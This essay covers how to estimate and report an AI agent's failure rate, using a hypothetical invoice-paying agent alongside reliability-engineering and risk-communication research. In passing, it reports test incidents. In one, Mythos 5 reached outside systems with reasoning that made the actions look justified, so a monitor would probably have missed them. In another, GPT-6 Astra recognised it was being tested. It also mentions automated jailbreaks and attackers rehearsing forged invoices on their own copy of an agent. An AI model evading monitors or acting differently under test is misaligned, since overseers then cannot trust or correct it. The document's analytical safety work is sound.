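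A good score against known attacks is useful but may not last. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result at the time on an outside company's prompt injection benchmark. Four months earlier, UK AISI had introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that get past safeguards on many different requests. Jailbreaks aren't the same as prompt injections, but the technique shows that attackers can automate the search for weaknesses. A calculated bound may also stop holding if it assumes, as the one from Solko-Breslin and colleagues does, that attackers can't change the tools' error rates.

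A fraudster who can buy the same agent as a company can try 1,000 forged invoices on their own copy and send the company only the one that worked. The company sees a single attempt, so its record of blocked attacks is a poor guide to the chance that the next one succeeds.

### What is easier to check in an agent

Agents are also easier to study than reactors in some ways. Nobody can rerun the Three Mile Island accident with one valve changed, but Järviniemi and colleagues could restart Mythos 5 just before its attack, change one fact at a time and count the results. They used simulated tools without internet access, so the replays put nobody at risk.

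Exact copies make it practical to check for changes between versions. A company can keep 5,000 past invoices and run every new version on them overnight. If an update raised the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, only about 0.7% of runs would have no errors. A rise to 2 in 10,000 would be much harder to notice, since 37% of runs would have none. The check also works only while the developer keeps both versions available and doesn't send some of the invoices to a different language model.

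Reruns can also reveal some shared causes of failure. A tester can run each task many times to measure how strongly the results cluster by task, or give the same faulty instruction to 100 copies of an agent and count how many fail. The second test covers only faulty instructions that someone has thought to try.

Complete logs let investigators change the definition of failure afterwards and recount, or search for incidents that nobody noticed. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four earlier incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also had internet access but had been missed in that review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and found no other incident of similar or worse severity.

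That is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is tiny. Applying the rule of three to 481 million transcripts would give an upper bound of about 6 in a billion. That figure would be meaningless even without the four known incidents, because in most of those runs the agent had no route to an outside system. The program that reads the logs can also miss failures. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents, because the written reasoning made the actions look justified.

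Replays help least with the problem of an agent recognising that it is being tested, because a replay is itself a simulation that the agent may recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

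## Estimating the chance that the claim itself is wrong

An assessor can rarely be certain that every assumption behind an agent's claimed failure rate holds. But even with a rough probability that the claim is wrong, the assessor can calculate how much this doubt matters. When the claimed rate is very low, the doubt usually matters more than the rate itself.

### A probability that holds only if the argument does

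Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

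Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a second term of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would therefore barely change the overall probability of catastrophe.

An estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by nearly 1, so the chance that a flaw made it too high does little to offset the chance that a flaw made it too low. For ordinary probabilities, the correction for possible flaws is trivial, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take such reports at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate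 to about one in 10 million.

Risk analysts usually divide their doubts into parameter and model uncertainty. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it overlooks slips in the calculation and mistakes in the underlying theory. They ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the risk model applies it adequately to the case, and whether the calculation is correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

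P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(risk model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

| What failed | Historical example | A similar failure for the invoice vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it | The agent has no stable failure rate, because it behaves differently when it suspects a test |
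| Risk model | The designers of a 1954 nuclear test ignored the reactions of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 | The second check misses the same errors that the agent makes |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another metric | Someone divides by the wrong number of invoices |

Ord and colleagues estimate rough values of P(not A) from how often experts make mistakes in other fields. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, and a sample of papers in two leading journals had errors in about 11% of statistical results. These rates make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic, although none of them measures how often risk assessments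 reach a wrong conclusion, since many slips change nothing important and many flawed papers are never retracted.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle accelerators, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year of creating a particle that could convert the planet into another form of matter. The physicists' argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

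The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions haven't destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. The accelerator ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original. The case is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

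That makes P(X | not A) the difficult number for the larger collider near Geneva. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the total probability must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the collider's safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, which Ord and colleagues consider generous, the chance of disaster if it failed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given a good reason to set it that low. They don't estimate that chance themselves, so they haven't shown that the collider was dangerous, only that the decision depended on a number missing from the safety report.

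Some claimed probabilities of a collider disaster were far lower than one in a billion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind that figure, and a one in a million chance of disaster given a flaw, the total would be about 10⁻¹⁰, or 10³⁰ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

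The written analysis that Mangano co-authored had a better defence against error than a tiny probability, because it relied on three arguments and each later one covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail. The first was that black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that, if they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, as dangerous ones would have to. The third was that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

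### Why a stricter claim hardly helps

Engineers have turned the same reasoning into a limit on risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system with a claimed failure probability of at most *q*L. The assessor's confidence in the claim is *p*L, and if the claim is wrong, the failure probability is at most *q*H. The chance of failure the next time the system has to work is then no more than

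*p*L × *q*L + (1 − *p*L) × *q*H

In their example, the claim is one in a billion, the assessor is 99% confident in it, and the limit if it is wrong is 1 in 1,000:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The overall probability of failure is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

| Change to the example | Limit on the failure probability |
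|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Main claim a thousand times stricter | 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence of 99.9% instead of 99% | 1 in 1 million |
| If the claim is wrong, 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |

The last change comes from a fallback claim, a weaker limit that the assessor argues for separately and that should hold even if the main claim is wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a similar "chain of confidence", which combines a firm judgement about 99% of the probability with a cautious one about the remaining 1%.

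Without any fallback claim, *q*H is 1. Bishop and colleagues consider a new aircraft with a claimed accident probability of one in a million per flight. If the airline is 90% confident in the claim and knows nothing about the risk if the claim is wrong, it can only conclude that the risk of an accident on the first flight is at most about 10%. Few people believe that new airliners are that dangerous, so they must be relying on unwritten fallback claims, such as ones based on the results of test flights.

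Safety analyses often contain material that would support a weaker claim if the main one failed. Regulators are happy to see this material, though it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) similarly argues that they are right, because the material limits the risk when the main claim is wrong. It can do this only if the weaker claim doesn't depend on the same assumptions. A vendor who supports both claims with the same test invoices could lose both to one mistake in choosing those invoices.

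An assessor also can't make up for weak confidence by adding a safety margin. In the early 1990s, British nuclear experts couldn't agree that the software protecting the Sizewell B reactor would fail less than 1 time in 10,000 when needed. They settled on 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection, and later testing supported that figure. Some of the discussion seemed to assume that anyone fairly confident in 1 in 10,000 can treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates that an assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure to justify using 1 in 1,000, if there is no operating experience and no claimed limit on the failure rate should the stricter figure be wrong.

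### What the doubt costs the invoice company

Suppose the company considering the invoice agent is 99% sure that the theory behind the vendor's claim is adequate, 92% sure of the risk model and 99% sure of the calculation. Multiplying these gives about 90% confidence in the claim of 1 wrong payment in 10,000. If the claim is wrong, the company believes the rate is at most 1 in 100. The expected rate is then at most

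0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 1.1 in 1,000. Over 200,000 invoices, that is 218 wrong payments a year instead of 20.

The company has a 90% chance of about 20 errors or fewer in a year, and a 10% chance of a number that could be as high as 2,000. The average, 218, is useful for comparing the agent's expected cost with that of a clerk, but the company shouldn't plan on that many in a typical year. The average can also mislead when used for a different question. Treating 1.1 in 1,000 as the true rate would give a 34% chance of paying 1,000 invoices without an error, although the two cases together give about 81%.

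Ord and colleagues think this kind of correction is worth making mainly when the stakes are enormous. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire, for example, doesn't justify the analysis. For AI agents, the correction can be worth making at much lower stakes, because the chance that the claim is wrong may be 10% rather than 0.1%. Here the correction adds about 1 in 1,000 to the failure rate, which is enough to change a business decision.

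| What the vendor improves | Wrong payments to expect in a year, at most |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 218 |
| Main claim tightened to 1 in 100,000 | 202 |
| Confidence in the main claim raised to 95% | 119 |
| Fallback claim of 1 in 1,000, with 80% confidence that it holds if the main claim fails | 74 |
| The same fallback claim, with certainty | 38 |

The vendor already has some evidence for that fallback claim. It measured 1 error in 1,000 before adding the second check, so the claim should hold even if the check catches nothing. The claim wouldn't hold if the company's invoices are much harder than the vendor's, which is one reason to give it a probability of 80% rather than 100%.

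### How a clean record lowers the limit

Each invoice the agent pays correctly makes the bad case less likely. The 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues shows how to count this evidence without a detailed prior distribution. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which others later applied to automated vehicles.

Call the claimed rate *q* and the rate in the wrong case *z*. After *n* invoices without an error, Bayes' rule weights each case by how likely it made that record. The expected rate becomes

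[0.9 × *q* × (1 − *q*)^*n* + 0.1 × *z* × (1 − *z*)^*n*] / [0.9 × (1 − *q*)^*n* + 0.1 × (1 − *z*)^*n*]

The company doesn't know *z*, so it uses whichever value up to 1 in 100 gives the largest result. That value falls as the record grows. If *z* were much higher than about 1 in *n*, the agent would probably have made an error by now, and if it were much lower, errors would add little to the result. The worst value of *z* is about 2.2 in 1,000 after 500 clean invoices and about 3 in 10,000 after 5,000.

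| Invoices without an error | Expected failure rate, at most | Wrong payments to expect in a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 in 10,000 | 218 |
| 100 | 4.9 in 10,000 | 98 |
| 500 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 28 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 22 |

Keeping *z* fixed at 1 in 100 would make the estimate too optimistic, because it ignores agents that are only moderately worse than claimed. An agent that fails on 1 in 100 invoices has less than a 1% chance of paying 500 correctly. After 500 correct payments, the company would therefore almost rule out the case where the claim is wrong, and would get an expected failure rate of 1.1 in 10,000 instead of 1.8 in 10,000.

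The formula agrees with a published example. Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000, and report that about 1,000 accident-free trials are needed to bring the expected rate down to 1 in 10,000. With their numbers, the formula gives 0.94 in 10,000 after 1,000 trials.

These results look much better than the upper confidence bound from the rule of three, which is 6 in 10,000 after 5,000 clean invoices. The difference comes from the 90% starting confidence. The calculation also assumes that the invoices are representative and that the company notices every wrong payment. At 800 invoices a day, the company would process 5,000 in little more than a week, but a supplier might take a month to complain about a missing payment.

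The expected rate never falls below the claimed 1 in 10,000, however long the record grows, because the method assumes the least favourable rate that fits the claim. An assessor can get a lower rate only by adding another belief, such as some chance that the program has no faults. In the 2011 paper, an assessor is 99% confident that the rate is at most 5 in 10,000, including 90% confidence that there are no faults. After 1,000 clean trials, the expected rate is at most about 3 in 100,000. Such confidence that there are no faults might be reasonable for a short program that engineers have checked mathematically, but it is hard to defend for a language model.

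### After an error or an update

Sooner or later the agent may make a wrong payment during the trial, and the vendor will correct the cause. Starting a new count from zero seems cautious. But *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recalls an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the error, and to assume that the repair made no difference. For example, if the error comes on the 5,000th invoice, a vendor who starts again needs 30,000 clean invoices to support 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A vendor who keeps the record needs about 42,000 more. (After a late error the order can reverse, because the old record then contains so many successes.)

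Evidence about one version of an agent may not apply to the next. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that the usual statistical methods treat any change to a system or its use as invalidating earlier evidence. The paper proposes keeping some of that evidence if the assessor has good reason to think that the new version is no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. The assessor's confidence in the new version then can't exceed their confidence that the update did no harm, no matter how long the old version ran without failure.

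Suppose the old invoice agent's record is so long that nobody doubts its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the company is 95% confident that an update made it no worse. If the update did make it worse, the error rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Taking both possibilities into account, the company should expect up to 119 wrong payments a year before the new version has a record of its own. After 500 invoices without an error, that upper limit falls to 28.

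The 95% would be easy to defend if the vendor's only change were to add an independent check that can block payments but can't cause them. It would be much harder to defend if the change were a new language model, which may make some failures rarer and others more common, as GPT-6 Astra did.

In a weaker version of the "no worse" argument, the assessor believes only that systems like the new one are usually at least as good as systems like the old one. More evidence that the old system is safe can then eventually reduce confidence in the new one. This happens because a very long clean record suggests that the old system was exceptionally safe, which makes it more likely that the new one is worse.

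Evidence from before a change is often worth less than its quantity suggests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either keeping or discarding all of it. In the paper's example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for future work. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) finds that old evidence helps most while the new version has little record of its own, and that its value depends on the strength of the analysis of the change.

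### When a clean record becomes suspicious

The updating formula assumes that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. In one example, the assessor assigns a 5% probability to failures clustering and a 5% probability to failures tending to alternate with successes.

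At first, a clean record raises this assessor's confidence almost as much as it would if they were certain that the trials were independent. As the record grows, their confidence peaks and eventually falls towards zero, even though the system never fails, because failures may be clustered. In the most extreme case, the trials either all fail or all succeed, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length. Further successes then provide no evidence about its failure rate.

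Salako and Zhao suggest two practical explanations for a record that is too good: the tests were too easy, or whoever checked the results missed the failures. Suppose the invoice company thinks there is a 5% chance that its error detector is broken and never reports anything. If the agent's true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a working detector would report no errors in 30,000 invoices only 5% of the time, but a broken one would always report none. After such a record, the chance that the detector is broken rises to about 51%.

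The company could settle that doubt by planting a few wrong payments. The complete loss of confidence in Salako and Zhao's example also results partly from their cautious assumptions, which allow for trials that are perfectly correlated forever. They report preliminary signs that the effect is much smaller if the assessor allows some chance that the program has no faults. Their method doesn't cover a failure rate that changes over time, as it may after a software update.

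### Where the confidence figure comes from

All these calculations need a starting confidence, which is their weakest point. The company can see how much its guess matters by changing only the 90%, which gives the following limits on yearly wrong payments.

| Confidence in the claim | Before use | After 500 clean invoices | After 5,000 clean invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| 90% | 218 | 36 | 22 |
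| 50% | 1,010 | 131 | 31 |

Before use, the limit depends almost entirely on the company's guess. After 5,000 invoices without a failure, even a company that began with 50% confidence has a limit only about 1.5 times the vendor's claim. This is reassuring for frequent, minor failures. For a failure that could bankrupt the company the first time, the before-use column matters most.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such a confidence figure for a safety case about the use of AI in cyberattacks. They examined a small part, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven judgements, such as whether monitoring would detect the attack within a day.

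Barrett and colleagues gave the seven judgements illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them, which assumes independence, gives about 17% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts instead gives 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% by either method, the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgement. They expect that to be very hard, especially for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system.

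The inputs were invented, so the low results aren't evidence that any real AI system is unsafe. They are low partly because every extra judgement lowers the total, which means a more thorough argument can score worse than a careless one. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim would raise the total. The numbers were more useful for deciding which doubts to resolve first. Resolving one doubt about detecting attacks would raise the 17% to about 25%, while resolving another about the shutdown would raise it only to about 20%.

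To estimate the inputs, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 experts simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The panel gave estimates in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the answers after each one. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight objections to the safety case was valid. Its estimates were 62% to 73% for seven of the objections and 19% for the eighth, which was that the AI system might hide its abilities from testers.

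The simulated experts agreed closely, and Barrett and colleagues count reproducibility as an advantage of the method. But 50 copies of one language model are likely to share the same mistakes. The model's good calibration on public forecasting questions is also limited evidence that it is well calibrated on objections to a safety case, because nobody had the right answers to check those estimates against.

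*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough figures on the grounds that a decision-maker who can't avoid a choice has nothing better. Doing nothing is also a choice, so this is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't justify trusting that estimate to two decimal places.

The record of similar claims would be a better source. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims proved wrong, and by how much. Strigini mentions a planned report on Airworthiness Directives, the orders that aviation regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in an approved aircraft. Counting these orders would be more informative than collecting famous cases such as the Therac-25 or the 787's batteries, which people remember because the claims failed. But an order shows only that the regulator found a danger, and the accident rate may still have been below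 the claimed limit.

Suppose a regulator followed 100 vendors' claims about agents and found that 12 were wrong. The 95% interval for the share of wrong claims would be about 6% to 20%. If the true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100 when a claim is wrong, the invoice company's limit before use would be between about 150 and 420 wrong payments a year. Some of the other 88 claims might also be wrong, because a small customer may process too few invoices to find out. The regulator could still use the 12 known errors to see how far the true rates exceeded the claims, and so to judge whether 1 in 100 is a reasonable limit when a claim is wrong.

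## How to report the number together with the doubt

The invoice company is 90% confident in the vendor's claim of at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000. The other 10% raises the number of wrong payments it should expect in a year from 20 to as many as 218. A manager who hears only "1 in 10,000" or only "218" will miss either the doubt about the claim or the fact that the agent will probably make far fewer than 218 wrong payments.

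| Format | What it could look like for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 1 in 10,000 | Gives no sign of how good the evidence is |
| Interval | 0 to 10 in 10,000, from 3,000 tests without an error | Covers only the luck of the sample |
| Probability distribution | 90% chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, 8% chance of a rate between that and 1 in 1,000, 2% chance of a higher rate | Somebody has to supply the probabilities, often with little to go on |
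| Order-of-magnitude band | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | The top is ten times the bottom |
| Figure with a rating of the evidence | 1 in 10,000, low confidence | Nobody can put "low" into a calculation |

### What an interval leaves out

The formula for an upper confidence bound uses only the number of tests, the number of failures and the chosen confidence level. The same number of failures in 3,000 invoices therefore gives the vendor the same bound whether the invoices were easy or hard, and whether the grader was careful or careless. The bound accounts for sampling error, meaning the chance that the vendor happened to draw an unusually favorable set of invoices, but not for the chance that the invoices differ systematically from those the agent will handle in use.

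More tests from the same source would narrow the interval without removing that doubt, as with the vendor's records of changed bank details.

### The case for one average, and what it hides

A single average that includes all the doubt is useful because a regulator can compare it with a limit, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the mean accident frequency, and an insurer can add it to other risks. It also stops a vendor from advertising a low figure and putting the doubt in an appendix.

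However, two different agents can have the same average. Suppose the company knows from long experience that agent A makes 10.9 wrong payments in 10,000. Agent B is new, and the company thinks there is a 90% chance that its rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 100 in 10,000. The expected number of wrong payments is 218 a year for both agents. If the company's clerks make only 100 a year, it would reject both agents.

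For agent A, that is the right decision, and further tests won't change it. For agent B, the company should first run a trial of 500 invoices. The agent has about an 86% chance of making no errors in the trial, which would lower the expected number of wrong payments to about 22 a year, far fewer than the clerks make. The average of 218 does not show that such a small trial would probably reverse the decision.

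### Rating the evidence separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports likelihood and confidence on separate scales. The likelihood scale defines words as probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. For example, the IPCC's 2021 report gives, with high confidence, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Using both scales lets readers distinguish a well-studied 66% from a guess of 66%, but the IPCC has no rule for combining them, so readers who need a single number have to come up with their own.

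The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) comes closer to reporting a single number. In its 2018 guidance, it asks assessors to list the sources of uncertainty, express the combined effect of as many as possible as a probability, and describe the rest in words, making clear that the conclusion depends on them. When EFSA assessed the combined effects of pesticide residues in food in 2020, its experts calculated people's exposure, then judged how far gaps in the data and methods could change the result. They concluded, with varying degrees of certainty, that the risk was below the threshold for regulatory action. This approach suits a regulator with a limit to apply, but the final probability is an expert judgement, and other experts might reach a different one.

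In medicine, many guideline panels use the GRADE system to rate evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* cites a definition of evidence quality as the extent to which confidence in an estimate is sufficient to support a recommendation. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses levels for faults such as biased methods, inconsistent results, or patients unlike those the guideline covers. For example, the World Health Organization advised in 2023 against using sugar substitutes to control weight, but rated the overall evidence as low certainty.

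Under similar rules, the vendor's tests of the invoice agent might lose one level because they didn't use the deployer's invoices and another because the vendor may have published only its best results. A list of faults like this shows the vendor what to fix, but it doesn't estimate how many wrong payments the deployer should expect.

### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is a poor way to describe risks that people know little about. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. There are three reasonable answers to how strongly to expect a star:

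- Belief is the share of the die that certainly has a star, or 1/6.
- Plausibility is the share that could have one, or 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- A probability estimated from the three visible sides is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance. Lohn suggests writing a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty that an event will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The corresponding probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Judgements of (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) therefore both give a probability of 25%, but the first comes from an expert who thinks only chance is left to decide the outcome, and the second from one who knows almost nothing.

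The same can happen with the invoice vendor's claim. The last column below again uses a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 if the claim is wrong. The lower figure includes only the evidence against the claim, and the higher figure also treats all the ignorance as counting against it.

| Evidence for the claim | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability that the claim is right | Wrong payments to expect in a year, at most |
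|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 86% | 218 to 812 |
| 6% | 1% | 93% | 86% | 40 to 1,881 |

The second company should gather more evidence before it decides, which the 86% doesn't show. But if it has to decide today, it must still choose a number between 40 and 1,881, and the method gives no rule for choosing it. A probability distribution over the failure rate could also show that the second company knows less. Lohn objects that distributions force analysts to assume a shape they can rarely justify.

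Combining the judgments of several experts is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each assigns the remaining percentage to "don't know", their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If each assigns it to "no catastrophe", their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that Belief and Plausibility may be no more accurate than probabilities. The brief's most practical advice, which needs no new mathematics, is that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

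### Orders of magnitude

Another option is to claim less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, "PRA for AI", that borrows from the risk assessments of nuclear plants and spacecraft. Where there is little failure history, assessors assign each risk broad bands for likelihood and severity, typically an order of magnitude wide. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

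The recorded assumptions are probably the most valuable part. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a failed assumption can invalidate a whole safety assessment, and that many current assessments don't document their assumptions. With a written list, a deployer who learns that the agent has a new language model can look up which estimates depended on the old one.

The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too wide for some decisions. A band from 1 to 10 in 10,000 means 20 to 200 wrong payments a year, which doesn't show whether the agent would make more or fewer errors than the company's clerks, who make 100. Adding up bands also requires choosing a point in each one to represent the risk. The ordinary midpoint of this band is 5.5 in 10,000, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 3.2. The true rate may also lie outside the band.

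### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Vendors may fear that customers will distrust a number that comes with a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one example from the first experiment, people read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read only that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

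The table pools the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.5 medium.

| What readers saw beside the number | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that the number is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

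The fifth experiment involved 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but didn't significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) had 10,519 people in 12 countries read how many older people with Covid-19 needed hospital care. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning significantly reduced trust in the source. A vendor who adds "actual results may vary" therefore tells the customer less than one who gives a range, and probably loses more trust.

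These results may be too optimistic for vendors, because most of the sources were official statisticians and scientists. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment on the side effects of an acne medicine in which giving a range made the messenger less credible. A narrow range did not reduce credibility when it came from a local clinician rather than a drug company, and an AI vendor is more like the drug company.

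However, hiding the doubt can do more harm later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial of vaccine announcements, concludes that sounding certain can help at first but do damage in the long run if the certainty isn't justified. An invoice vendor who promises 20 wrong payments a year and delivers 74 would face a similar problem.

Readers should rely on a number less when its range is wide, so maximising trust is also the wrong aim. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people noticed that there was a range, but halving or doubling its width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was.

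### What officials do with a range

Professionals are not much better at taking uncertainty into account. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed about 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at development bank workshops and offices. Participants estimated the effect of a school programme, saw new results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and revised their estimates. They paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, and ended up with ranges 31% narrower than the evidence and their own starting beliefs justified. The researchers' bias was not significantly smaller than the policymakers'. Participants responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

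A larger experiment is less encouraging about reporting sample sizes. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programmes, each with up to 15 facts about the programme and its evaluation.

| Change in the description | Increase in the chance that an official recommends the programme |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
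| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

The officials also rated a study's methods as better when its effect was large, even though the study was otherwise the same. Only 0.7% of those invited took part, and the experiment was about the benefits of programmes, not failure rates. Still, a very low claimed failure rate might similarly lead officials to think the testing behind it was better than it was. The two studies are compatible if officials give little weight to precision in any form, but slightly more when they see a count.

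Showing the separate estimates behind a range may also help. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues gave 217 policymakers a range of temperature forecasts (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*). Those who also saw each climate model's forecast as a separate dot generally moved their estimates closer to the evidence. An assessor could likewise list the failure rate from each plausible risk model instead of a single range. But the format made no difference to a comparison group of business students, so a regulator should test a format on its own staff.

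*Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 413 experimental studies and found that almost all the research dealt with uncertainty that can be expressed as probabilities. A later study, *Seeing Uncertainty* (Lammers, Puimège and colleagues, 2025), included doubts that nobody can quantify. It tracked civil servants' eyes while they read about a procurement decision. The researchers had expected numerical uncertainty to distract readers from the unquantified doubts, but it made them concentrate on those doubts more. It also affected their decisions, but not how confident they felt. This is only one study, but it suggests putting the interval and the untested assumptions on the same page.

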